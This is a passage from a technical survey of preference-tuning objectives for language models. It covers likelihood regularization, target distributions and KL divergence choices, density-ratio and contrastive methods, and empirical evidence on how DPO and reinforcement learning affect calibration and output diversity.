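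These results weaken both views. Preference tuning does not have to cause large falls in likelihood, since a tiny adjustment avoids much of the fall with little downside. But avoiding these falls did little to improve average chat scores, so supporters of a likelihood term need evidence from other measures.

### Likelihood terms in reward models

Generative training can also regularize the reward network in RLHF. This network usually starts as a language model. NVIDIA, for example, replaced the model's final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Training on ratings or comparisons does nothing to keep the network good at predicting text.

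*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the NLL term carries over to this case, where it constrains the network to keep predicting text accurately. With a reward $r_\theta$ and token probabilities from the same network, the loss would be

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x).$$

Computing the second term requires keeping the original output layer next to the new one.

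The preference and likelihood losses conflict less in a reward network with two output layers than in DPO. DPO uses a response's log-probability both as its score and as its probability, so the two losses can push the same number toward different values. The reward network outputs the score and the probability separately, so the losses interact only through the shared layers beneath. A large enough network could satisfy both losses.

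The purpose is also different. Nobody samples answers from a reward network, so the term is worth adding only if it improves the rankings. If the classic results apply here, it should help most when comparisons are scarce or when the network scores unfamiliar responses. A useful test would be whether the term narrows the gap that Pukdee and colleagues found between reward models trained on matching comparisons and ones trained on other datasets.

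### Faithful to which distribution?

An NLL term on chosen responses keeps the model close to whatever produced those responses, which is not the pretrained distribution or an ideal assistant. A chosen response is only the better of two, so in the earlier example with responses A and B, adding the likelihood term made the preferred answer less likely than DPO alone did. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, the responses come from many models, and the term trains the new model to imitate that mixture. When no verified answer was available, NVIDIA limited this problem by using its reward model to keep only examples with high-quality chosen responses.

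Liu and colleagues' derivation allows other baselines that the preference data cover, and they mention the initial model's own responses as an option. The choice of baseline strongly affects generative fidelity. The next table shows the example with three answers after adding an NLL term with a weight of 0.1. The reference model starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and the chosen answer wins every comparison.

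| NLL term on | Chosen | Rejected | Other | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Samples from the reference model | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

When the likelihood term uses samples from the reference model, the third answer keeps exactly its original probability, and the comparison only redistributes the 0.80 that the two compared answers shared. This holds for any positive weight on the likelihood term, though a larger weight weakens the preference. Keeping the third answer at 0.20 is sensible if developers trust the reference model on answers that nobody compared, but it is a mistake if that answer is gibberish.

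Both versions of the term apply only to responses to the prompts in the training set. A model can maintain the likelihood of its chat answers and still lose knowledge that those prompts don't require, so some developers add likelihood terms on pretraining text instead.

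## The view that preferences should be fitted as a distribution

A preference loss and a likelihood term can have different optima, so their relative weight determines where training ends. On a third view, developers should first specify the distribution they want the model to have, then choose a loss that measures the distance to it. This resembles Minka's argument that a model has only one correct likelihood. It also distinguishes choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one.

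### The target in reinforcement learning

RLHF already has a target distribution. The derivation of DPO showed that maximizing the KL-regularized reward is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The right reward can make any distribution $p$ the target, as long as the reference model gives some probability to every response that $p$ does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward amounts to $\beta\log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is positive for responses that are less likely under the reference model than under $p$ and negative for those that are more likely.

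Generative distributional control, which Khalifa and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the target instead of a reward. Suppose every response must meet a condition, such as containing no curse words. The target is then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the forbidden responses removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. Developers can also make requests about the distribution as a whole, for example that half of all generated biographies contain more female than male pronouns. A judge comparing two biographies has no way to express that wish. The method handles it with the target

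$$p(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big),$$

where each $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the text, and developers adjust the $\lambda_i$ until the features have the desired averages.

### Covering the target or concentrating on part of it

There are two KL divergences between a model $\pi$ and a target $p$. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the target's responses and penalizes the model for missing any of them. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own responses and penalizes it for producing responses that are rare under the target. Both are zero only when $\pi=p$, so the choice between them can affect the optimum only when the model can't match the target.

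Suppose the target splits nearly all its probability between two good answers, and the model can only reach one of two approximations.

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence is lower for the broad model, which gives both good answers but also gives a bad one 30 percent of the time. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow model, which is almost always right but very rarely gives answer B. Researchers call the broad fit mode-covering and the narrow fit mode-seeking.

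Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, compared these two divergences with others from the same family. An f-divergence is defined by a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

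Training therefore needs only samples from the model and a way to score them under the target. For the forward divergence, each sample gets a weight of $p/\pi_\theta$. In the narrow model above, this weight is about 0.5 for answer A and 50 for answer B, which appears once in a hundred samples, so the gradient is correct on average but very noisy.

In a task that rewarded a particular sentiment, GPT-2 trained with the reverse divergence had the highest sentiment score and the lowest entropy. Across tasks, the forward divergence gave high diversity but weak alignment to the preference. When the task was to include a given word, the forward method ended up further from the target than the other methods even when measured in forward KL, probably because of the noisy gradient. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, gave one of the best tradeoffs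 in every experiment. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, though that is still small by current standards. When Go and colleagues used a model that could represent the target exactly, entropy under the reverse divergence fell early in training but then recovered, as the theory predicts.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, defend mode-seeking because a broad fit can put a lot of probability on poor answers that lie between the good ones. They also argue that DPO minimizes the forward divergence to the RLHF target. Their method draws several responses and compares two distributions over just those responses, one based on rewards and the other on the model's log-ratios. With two responses, and a judge's verdict in place of the rewards, the forward version of this comparison is the DPO loss. Because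 this loss covers only the two responses in the pair, it doesn't prevent the probability of other responses from falling, so DPO need not preserve diversity.

Mode-covering also applies only to the target distribution, not to everything the model knew before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reverse-KL training may preserve old knowledge better because it can shift the responses relevant to the new task without disturbing the rest.

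### When the target itself is narrow

A better fit doesn't help if the target has little diversity. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability that the RLHF target gives to the best strategy. If the reference model uses that strategy with probability $q$, and its reward exceeds all others by at least $\Delta$, the bound is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}.$$

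With $q=0.1$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the target uses the best strategy at least 94 percent of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raises that minimum to 99.96 percent.

Equal rewards don't guarantee diversity either. If the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.20 and 0.002, and both earn the same reward, the target keeps the ratio of 100 to 1 at every $\beta$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that diversity collapse can result from optimizing the objective correctly. They rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward regions. They report that this improved both quality and diversity with either direction of KL penalty, and that neither penalty was enough without the rescaling.

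*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead presents other f-divergences as a neglected remedy for lost diversity. Some of the disagreement is about terms. Switching the *penalty* from reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, changes the target, whereas switching the direction of the divergence used to *fit* a fixed target does not. More coverage also isn't always useful. In an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL penalty worked better for mathematics, probably because the forward KL penalty kept entropy higher than the task needed.

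### Reading the target off the comparisons

The methods above need a reward or an explicit target. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as distribution learning, and infers the target from the comparisons themselves. It assumes that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$, and that people choose between responses $a$ and $b$ according to its probabilities:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(a|x)^\gamma}{\pi^*(a|x)^\gamma+\pi^*(b|x)^\gamma}.$$

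The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the ideal probabilities influence people's choices. With enough comparisons, we can then work out the ratios between these probabilities, which determine the whole distribution.

The paper derives three objectives from this assumption. Preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE) fits the language model directly, usually with a KL penalty:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\right)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

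Preference distillation first fits a reward network $\hat r$, then trains the language model to predict the network's choice probabilities instead of the raw verdicts. The third objective is the reverse divergence to the estimated ideal model, which amounts to RLHF with an entropy bonus:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+\gamma H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

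With more comparisons, developers should be able to rely less on the reference model and reduce $\beta$. But as $\beta$ approaches zero, ordinary RLHF converges on the single highest-reward answer, and if $\beta$ stays fixed, the reference keeps influencing the model however many comparisons are collected. With the entropy bonus, the optimum is still a full distribution as $\beta$ goes to zero, proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\gamma)$.

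For all three objectives without the KL penalty, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the forward divergence from the ideal model shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For PMLE the bound is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models training can choose from, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $C$ measures how well the compared responses cover those the ideal model would give. The proof assumes that the ideal model is among the candidates. In the reverse-KL bound, the coverage constant multiplies only the complexity of the reward networks, which may be much smaller than that of the candidate models. The paper offers this as an explanation of why RLHF often outperforms DPO.

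The bounds give little information about training at realistic scale. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|\approx 9\times10^{10}$, so even with $C=\gamma=1$ the PMLE bound falls to 1 only with about 90 billion comparisons. The hidden constant also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Without its KL penalty, PMLE still depends only on a margin, so endpoints A and B of the three-answer example have the same loss. Only the coverage assumption rules out A, and the example violates that assumption. The penalty separates the two endpoints because A is much further from the reference model.

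The table shows results for Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with summaries written by people. Each new objective appears below the established method it most resembles.

| Method | Win rate, 2.8B | KL from reference, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B | KL from reference, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| PMLE | 49.1 | 31.4 | 59.0 | 24.2 |
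| REBEL (regression on reward differences) | 71.0 | 25.7 | 82.5 | 29.8 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 28.4 | 83.9 | 29.1 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 24.9 | 82.0 | 24.4 |
| Reverse KL | 73.0 | 25.9 | 84.0 | 24.1 |

The new objectives win every comparison, but mostly by 1 to 3 points, while the methods with a reward network beat those without one by more than 20 points. PMLE's much smaller divergence probably comes from its KL penalty, computed on fresh samples from the model. On chat, PMLE had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2 percent against DPO's 44.7, but the two scored nearly the same on two other benchmarks.

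### Density-ratio objectives

Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) instead targets the distribution $p_+$ of preferred responses. It uses individual responses labeled good or bad, and needs neither pairs nor a Bradley-Terry model. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) explains DDRO and proposes a more stable version.

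Both versions assume that the reference model is a mixture of the distributions of good and bad responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\alpha p_++(1-\alpha)p_-$. This would hold if people labeled the reference model's own samples and approved the same share $\alpha$ for every prompt. DDRO estimates the ratio $p_-/p_+$, which becomes very large for responses that people almost never approve. This makes training unstable, and the usual fix changes the loss, so the proof of convergence no longer applies.

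The relative version, RDRO, estimates $p_+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead. Under the mixture assumption this ratio can't exceed $1/\alpha$. Writing $T$ for a response's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the loss averages

$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{T})-T\quad\text{over good responses and}\quad(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{T})\quad\text{over bad ones.}$$

The loss pushes a good response's probability up until it reaches $1/\alpha$ times its starting value, and pushes it back down above that point. The push on a bad response weakens as that response becomes unlikely. Unlike a margin loss, this loss has different values at the two endpoints of the three-answer example. With $\alpha=0.5$ and one good and one bad response, the total loss is 1.39 at the start, 2.45 at endpoint A and 1.04 at endpoint B.

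The target also stays very close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. That is 0.69 when people approve half of all responses, compared with 24 or more in the summarization table. This protects generative fidelity but limits improvement. At that approval rate, a brilliant answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries can become at most twice as common. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses has the same target, which gives A a probability of 0.70 in the earlier example with responses A and B.

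Takahashi and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the model's probabilities goes to zero as the amount of data grows, if the model class contains $p_+$. Their bound avoids the factor of $1/m^2$ in DDRO's bound, where $m$ is the smallest probability of any preferred response. But squared error is a weak criterion for text. If every 100-token response has a probability near $10^{-100}$, any model that also gives every response a tiny probability has a tiny squared error, even if it is wrong about which responses are likely.

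In tests on four Qwen and Llama models, RDRO's win rates were generally equal to or slightly better than DDRO's. The largest gain was from 15.7 to 17.3 percent on Llama 3 8B. On another dataset, where DPO could use the same responses as pairs, DPO did better on both Qwen models (12.4 against 8.8 percent on the larger one) and RDRO did better on both Llama models (17.1 against 16.0). These responses came from existing datasets rather than the models being tuned, so the mixture assumption was probably far from true.

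### Marginal likelihood

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, start from a process in which the model samples a response and the response then leads to the desired output with some probability. The marginal likelihood sums over all possible responses. Their method, MMPO, approximates the sum with the two responses in a preference pair and adds a term similar to DPO's:

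$$-\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big)-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l).$$

Each score $s$ is the response's log-probability under the model plus a number computed from the reference model, which training doesn't change.

The second term of this loss equals $-s_w+\log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, so the logarithms of the sum cancel and only $-s_w$ remains. Apart from a constant, MMPO as published in the paper's code is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In Bouchard and Triggs's terms, the DPO-style term is a discriminative likelihood, the other term is the likelihood of the pair as a whole, and adding them with equal weights gives purely generative training.

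The cancellation explains why Najafi and Fyshe found the method so stable when they varied $\beta$, which affects only the constant. It also means the rejected response has no effect on the gradient, although they describe MMPO as implicit preference optimization. The experiments are still useful as a comparison between DPO and likelihood training. Najafi and Fyshe trained on about 73,000 pairs for up to five epochs. The table shows each method at its highest win rate against the starting model, along with its average accuracy on ten tests of language understanding, including commonsense reasoning, science and reading comprehension.

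| Model | MMPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO win rate | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 68.1 | 34.1 | 16.3 | 32.8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 67.5 | 36.5 | 71.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.4 | 54.8 | 64.5 | 57.4 |

MMPO retained slightly more accuracy on the three small models, but DPO was ahead on both measures at 8 billion parameters. DPO was also ahead on the largest model when the methods were compared at their highest accuracy, with 59.2 percent against 56.4 for MMPO. On the smallest model, DPO's win rate against its own starting point was 16 percent, which suggests that the training failed. The pattern makes sense if MMPO is imitation, since small models have the most to gain from copying stronger models' answers. The 8B runs also updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have affected the comparison.

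### Rejected responses as samples for a normalizing constant

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive preference learning from likelihood in another way. They define a distribution

$$p_\theta(y|x)=\frac{\mu(y|x)}{Z_\theta(x)}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution that is easy to sample from, and fit it to preferred responses by maximum likelihood. The difficulty is $Z_\theta$, a sum over every possible response. They estimate it from the preferred response and $M$ samples from $\mu$. With $M=1$, the loss is exactly DPO's, and the rejected response serves as the sample.

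This interpretation suggests which rejected responses to use. The gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is an average over $p_\theta$, so the samples should be likely under $p_\theta$. Contrastive divergence, a method for estimating such gradients, starts from a real data point and takes a few random steps toward likely outcomes. The resulting algorithm, MC-PO, takes one step. It computes $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$ for each candidate and samples one with probability proportional to that value, which favors "hard negatives" that the model currently scores highly.

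On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 33.7 percent, MC-PO reached 35.8 percent, and MC-PO with three rejected responses per prompt reached 37.4 percent. Selecting the three responses at random gave only 34.4 percent, so the selection method mattered more than the number of responses. Picking the lowest-scoring candidate did worst. MC-PO increased training time by about 30 percent, and it helped less when all candidates came from the same model and resembled one another.

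Hard negatives are different from near-copies of the chosen response. DPO's win rate fell to 1.1 percent when the rejected response was the chosen one with two tokens swapped, in line with the earlier evidence on similar answers. When these corrupted copies were only one of several candidates, MC-PO reached 29.0 percent and DPO with random selection reached 23.6 percent.

The likelihood interpretation is weakened by the fact that $p_\theta$ is generally not the language model. The two are identical if $\beta=1$ and $\mu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but in that case $Z_\theta$ is always 1 and does not need to be estimated, and exact maximum likelihood is again ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. With other values of $\beta$, the optimal language model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_+/\mu)^{1/\beta}$, so an exact likelihood fit of $p_\theta$ can leave the language model with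 almost no diversity. In the example with responses A and B, where the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the odds of A are 7 to 3 among the chosen responses, but about 4,800 to 1 in the tuned model when $\beta=0.1$.

### Conditional training

Developers can also use preferences without training the model to make any response less likely. Conditional training puts a quality label before each response and trains the model to predict the response given the label. Users or developers supply the "good" label to get good answers. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* describes Chain of Hindsight, a 2023 method that puts the prompt, the desirable response and the undesirable response in one training sequence, with a positive or negative phrase before each response.

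This is generative training in the strict sense. The loss is the usual log score, which is strictly proper, and bad responses become examples of what the model should write after the "bad" label. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y|x,\text{good})\propto p(y|x)\,P(\text{good}|x,y),$$

so if the responses come from the reference model, the target is the same as RDRO's. It has the same limitation, since the model learns to match responses labeled good and not to exceed them. The protection is also incomplete, because the two labels share parameters and the training set still covers only some prompts.

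### Do choice rates reveal the right frequencies?

Inferring an ideal model from comparisons requires a link between how often people choose an answer and how often the model should give it. These rates can differ. For example, a model shouldn't repeat a common misconception, like the one discussed earlier, as often as people choose it. And if 95 percent of people slightly prefer one good poem to another, it doesn't follow that the model should write the preferred poem 19 times as often, because the choice rate measures how consistently people agree, not how much variety they want.

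The exponent $\gamma$ can adjust for this, but comparisons can't determine it, because the ideal models for different values of $\gamma$ all predict the same choices. If people choose A over B 90 percent of the time, the ideal model's odds of A over B are 3 to 1 with $\gamma=2$, 9 to 1 with $\gamma=1$, 81 to 1 with $\gamma=0.5$ and about 3.5 billion to 1 with $\gamma=0.1$.

Length causes a more serious problem. Suppose the ideal model refuses a harmless request once in a million times, always with the same short sentence, and otherwise writes one of countless good 100-token answers, each with a probability around $10^{-100}$. The refusal is then far more probable than any particular good answer, so the assumption implies that people prefer it, whatever the value of $\gamma$. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* shows this effect with a simulated judge,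 a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. With $\gamma=1$, the judge preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to those of at least 30 in 97 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent when it used the average log-probability per token instead.

DPO partly avoids this problem because it divides by the reference model's probability, which is also tiny for long responses. But if judges follow the rule with $\gamma=1$ and an implicit distribution $p^*$, DPO converges to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p^*)^{1/\beta}$, up to a constant. It recovers $p^*$ only if judges reward improvement over the reference model rather than absolute quality.

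Disagreement between people can also produce a target that nobody wants. In a simulation from the same paper, one judge likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. The first prefers lukewarm coffee to hot, and the second prefers it to iced, so a model that assumes a single judge learns to serve lukewarm coffee. Similarly, in a language experiment, a model trained on the mixed verdicts of one judge who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones produced many medium-length sentences. This didn't happen with a single judge who liked both kinds. Separating the two judges without knowing who gave each verdict worked in the coffee example but not in the language experiment.

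Proponents have a reasonable reply. *Beyond RLHF* points out that the Bradley-Terry part of the assumption is standard, and that theories of RLHF typically prove convergence to the best model for some reward without explaining why that reward is the right one to maximize. RLHF also has to convert preference strength into output frequency, and does so through $\beta$, which developers usually tune for win rate. Stating the assumption at least lets researchers test and replace it. The density-estimation results, for example, hold for a family of choice rules, including the length-normalized one, as long as the model and the judges follow the same rule.

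This is a good argument for stating a target, but it doesn't show that pairwise choices can determine one. Different choice rules can predict the same verdicts and still imply different ideal models, so more pairwise comparisons won't settle which rule is right. Developers would need other evidence about the variety people want, such as judgments of whole sets of answers. Otherwise they would have to specify that variety themselves, as is done for pronouns in biographies with generative distributional control.

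## Does preference tuning damage calibration and diversity?

People have reported damage to calibration and diversity more often than to any other part of generative fidelity. Many of the comparisons behind those reports change the loss, the data and the prompt format at once, so they are good evidence that something in post-training causes damage but weaker evidence that the preference loss does.

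### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with how often those options were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across bins of answers grouped by confidence. It rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF.

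Developers rarely publish this comparison now. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest study, with more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but less reliably so when they reasoned step by step first. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

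Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version given both fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the DPO stage harmed calibration, but the harm could come from the stage's new data, its new loss, or both.

### Why likelihood training gives calibrated answers

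The explanation offered by Nakkiran and colleagues, introduced earlier, is that pretraining should already have removed any miscalibration that is easy to correct. To see how much a correction would save, suppose that on some group of questions a model puts probability $c$ on its most likely answer, counting all wordings of it, and that this answer is right in a fraction $a$ of cases. Multiply the probability of every response that gives this answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the total is one. The average log loss changes by

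$$\log(1-c+c\,e^{\tau})-a\tau,$$

and the slope of this expression at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$, which is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. With $c=0.7$ and $a=0.6$, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 0.6 and saves 0.023 nats per response. That is a small saving, so the argument relies on pretraining to find fairly small improvements.

A language model also has to make the adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this takes only a small addition to the network if the model can already compute, at each token, how likely it is to give its most probable answer. They therefore expect calibration where a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes ten steps to solve.

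To test this, they trained small adapters on pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to predict the distribution of the model's answers to school mathematics problems without working through them. Where the adapter predicted this distribution well, the model was better calibrated.

Reasoning before answering can break calibration without any preference tuning. On school mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than it would in a calibrated model. Comparing a pretrained model that answers directly with a tuned model that reasons first therefore can't isolate the effect of tuning. Capability is a less serious confounder, since Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in pretrained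 models that answered directly.

### How a preference loss can create overconfidence

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but doesn't rule it out. A small example shows why overconfidence is likely. A model can't tell a group of questions apart, and each question has two possible answers, A and B. A is right 60 percent of the time, and the reference model is calibrated, giving A a probability of 0.6. Each preference pair contains both answers, with the right one marked as chosen.

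The Bradley-Terry model fits these verdicts with a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, the log-odds of 60 percent. DPO divides that gap by $\beta$ and adds it to the reference model's log-odds, which are also $\log 1.5$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log 1.5.$$

The table gives the optimum for several kinds of training on these questions.

| Training | Probability of A |
|---|---|
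| None (reference model) | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 0.60 |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 0.69 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.99 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$, plus a likelihood term with weight 0.1 | 0.69 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$, plus a likelihood term with weight 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward of 1 for a right answer, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.92 |

DPO learns a preference probability, $\sigma(\beta m)$, of exactly 0.6 for both values of $\beta$, as one would expect from a strictly proper score on the verdicts. This probability predicts which answer a judge will prefer. The loss doesn't calibrate the separate probability that the model gives answer A.

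The likelihood term pulls the model back toward 0.6, but only if its weight is substantial. A weight of 0.005, about what Pang and colleagues used for a 200-token solution in their mathematics experiments, makes almost no difference here. A term large enough to keep chosen responses likely may therefore be much too small to keep confidence accurate. These results are optima for a toy problem, and a real run stops earlier. The experiments below don't measure calibration under a blended loss.

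The last row shows that overconfidence doesn't require a margin loss. Reinforcement learning with a perfectly accurate reward also causes it, because a model gets more reward by always giving the likeliest answer. If A is correct 60 percent of the time and B is correct otherwise, a model that samples A 60 percent of the time is right 52 percent of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60 percent of the time.

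Grading can also encourage a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whom Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, point out that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only above 50 percent confidence. This scoring explains why models answer when they should abstain, but a model that always guesses can still have calibrated probabilities.

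### Which experiments isolate the loss

The cleanest comparison of losses is in *Know When You're Wrong* by Xie, Liu and Yao (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data separately with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. The data covered seven tasks, including reading comprehension, trivia and school mathematics. For classification tasks, they took confidence from the probabilities of the labels. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

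The table gives averages over the seven tasks. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GRPO and DPO both lowered calibration error (ECE), and only DPO reduced AUROC. These results only partly support their summary that both methods degrade the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it may have had little calibration left to lose. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points with GRPO and 3.1 with DPO, which could account for most of the fall in ECE.

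The large gap between supervised fine-tuning and the other two methods is still good evidence that the loss matters, but it probably overstates what ordinary fine-tuning would achieve. The training data included the same self-evaluation questions as the test, so supervised fine-tuning minimized log loss on the probabilities that ECE measured. Fine-tuning on chat answers doesn't train confidence as directly.

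The difference mattered in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate from 25 to 31 percent with the original model and from 2 to 84 percent with the fine-tuned one. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold had little effect.

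Evidence that the reward separately worsens calibration is weaker than one might expect. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones ignores confidence, and say that such training is known to worsen calibration. But calibration barely worsened in their own runs. Average ECE over four question sets went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral.

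The Llama average combines different results for familiar and unfamiliar questions. On the question set used for training, accuracy rose from 19 to 31 percent and ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257. On all three other sets ECE rose, in one case from 0.119 to 0.169. Perhaps the model became more decisive on all questions but more accurate mainly on the kind it was trained on. It is hard to be sure with only one familiar question set.

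The chat format can change a model's confidence even if its weights stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. Comparing a pretrained model on plain text with a tuned model in a chat template therefore mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the format. The Mistral comparison has less of this problem because every model received five worked examples in the same response style.

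Together, the experiments make it likely that preference losses preserve calibration less well than likelihood training. But they don't include a run that starts from a pretrained model, uses the same prompts and answers for DPO and fine-tuning, and tests confidence on questions unlike the training data.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Loss of diversity is easiest to measure on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of the Tulu recipe (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

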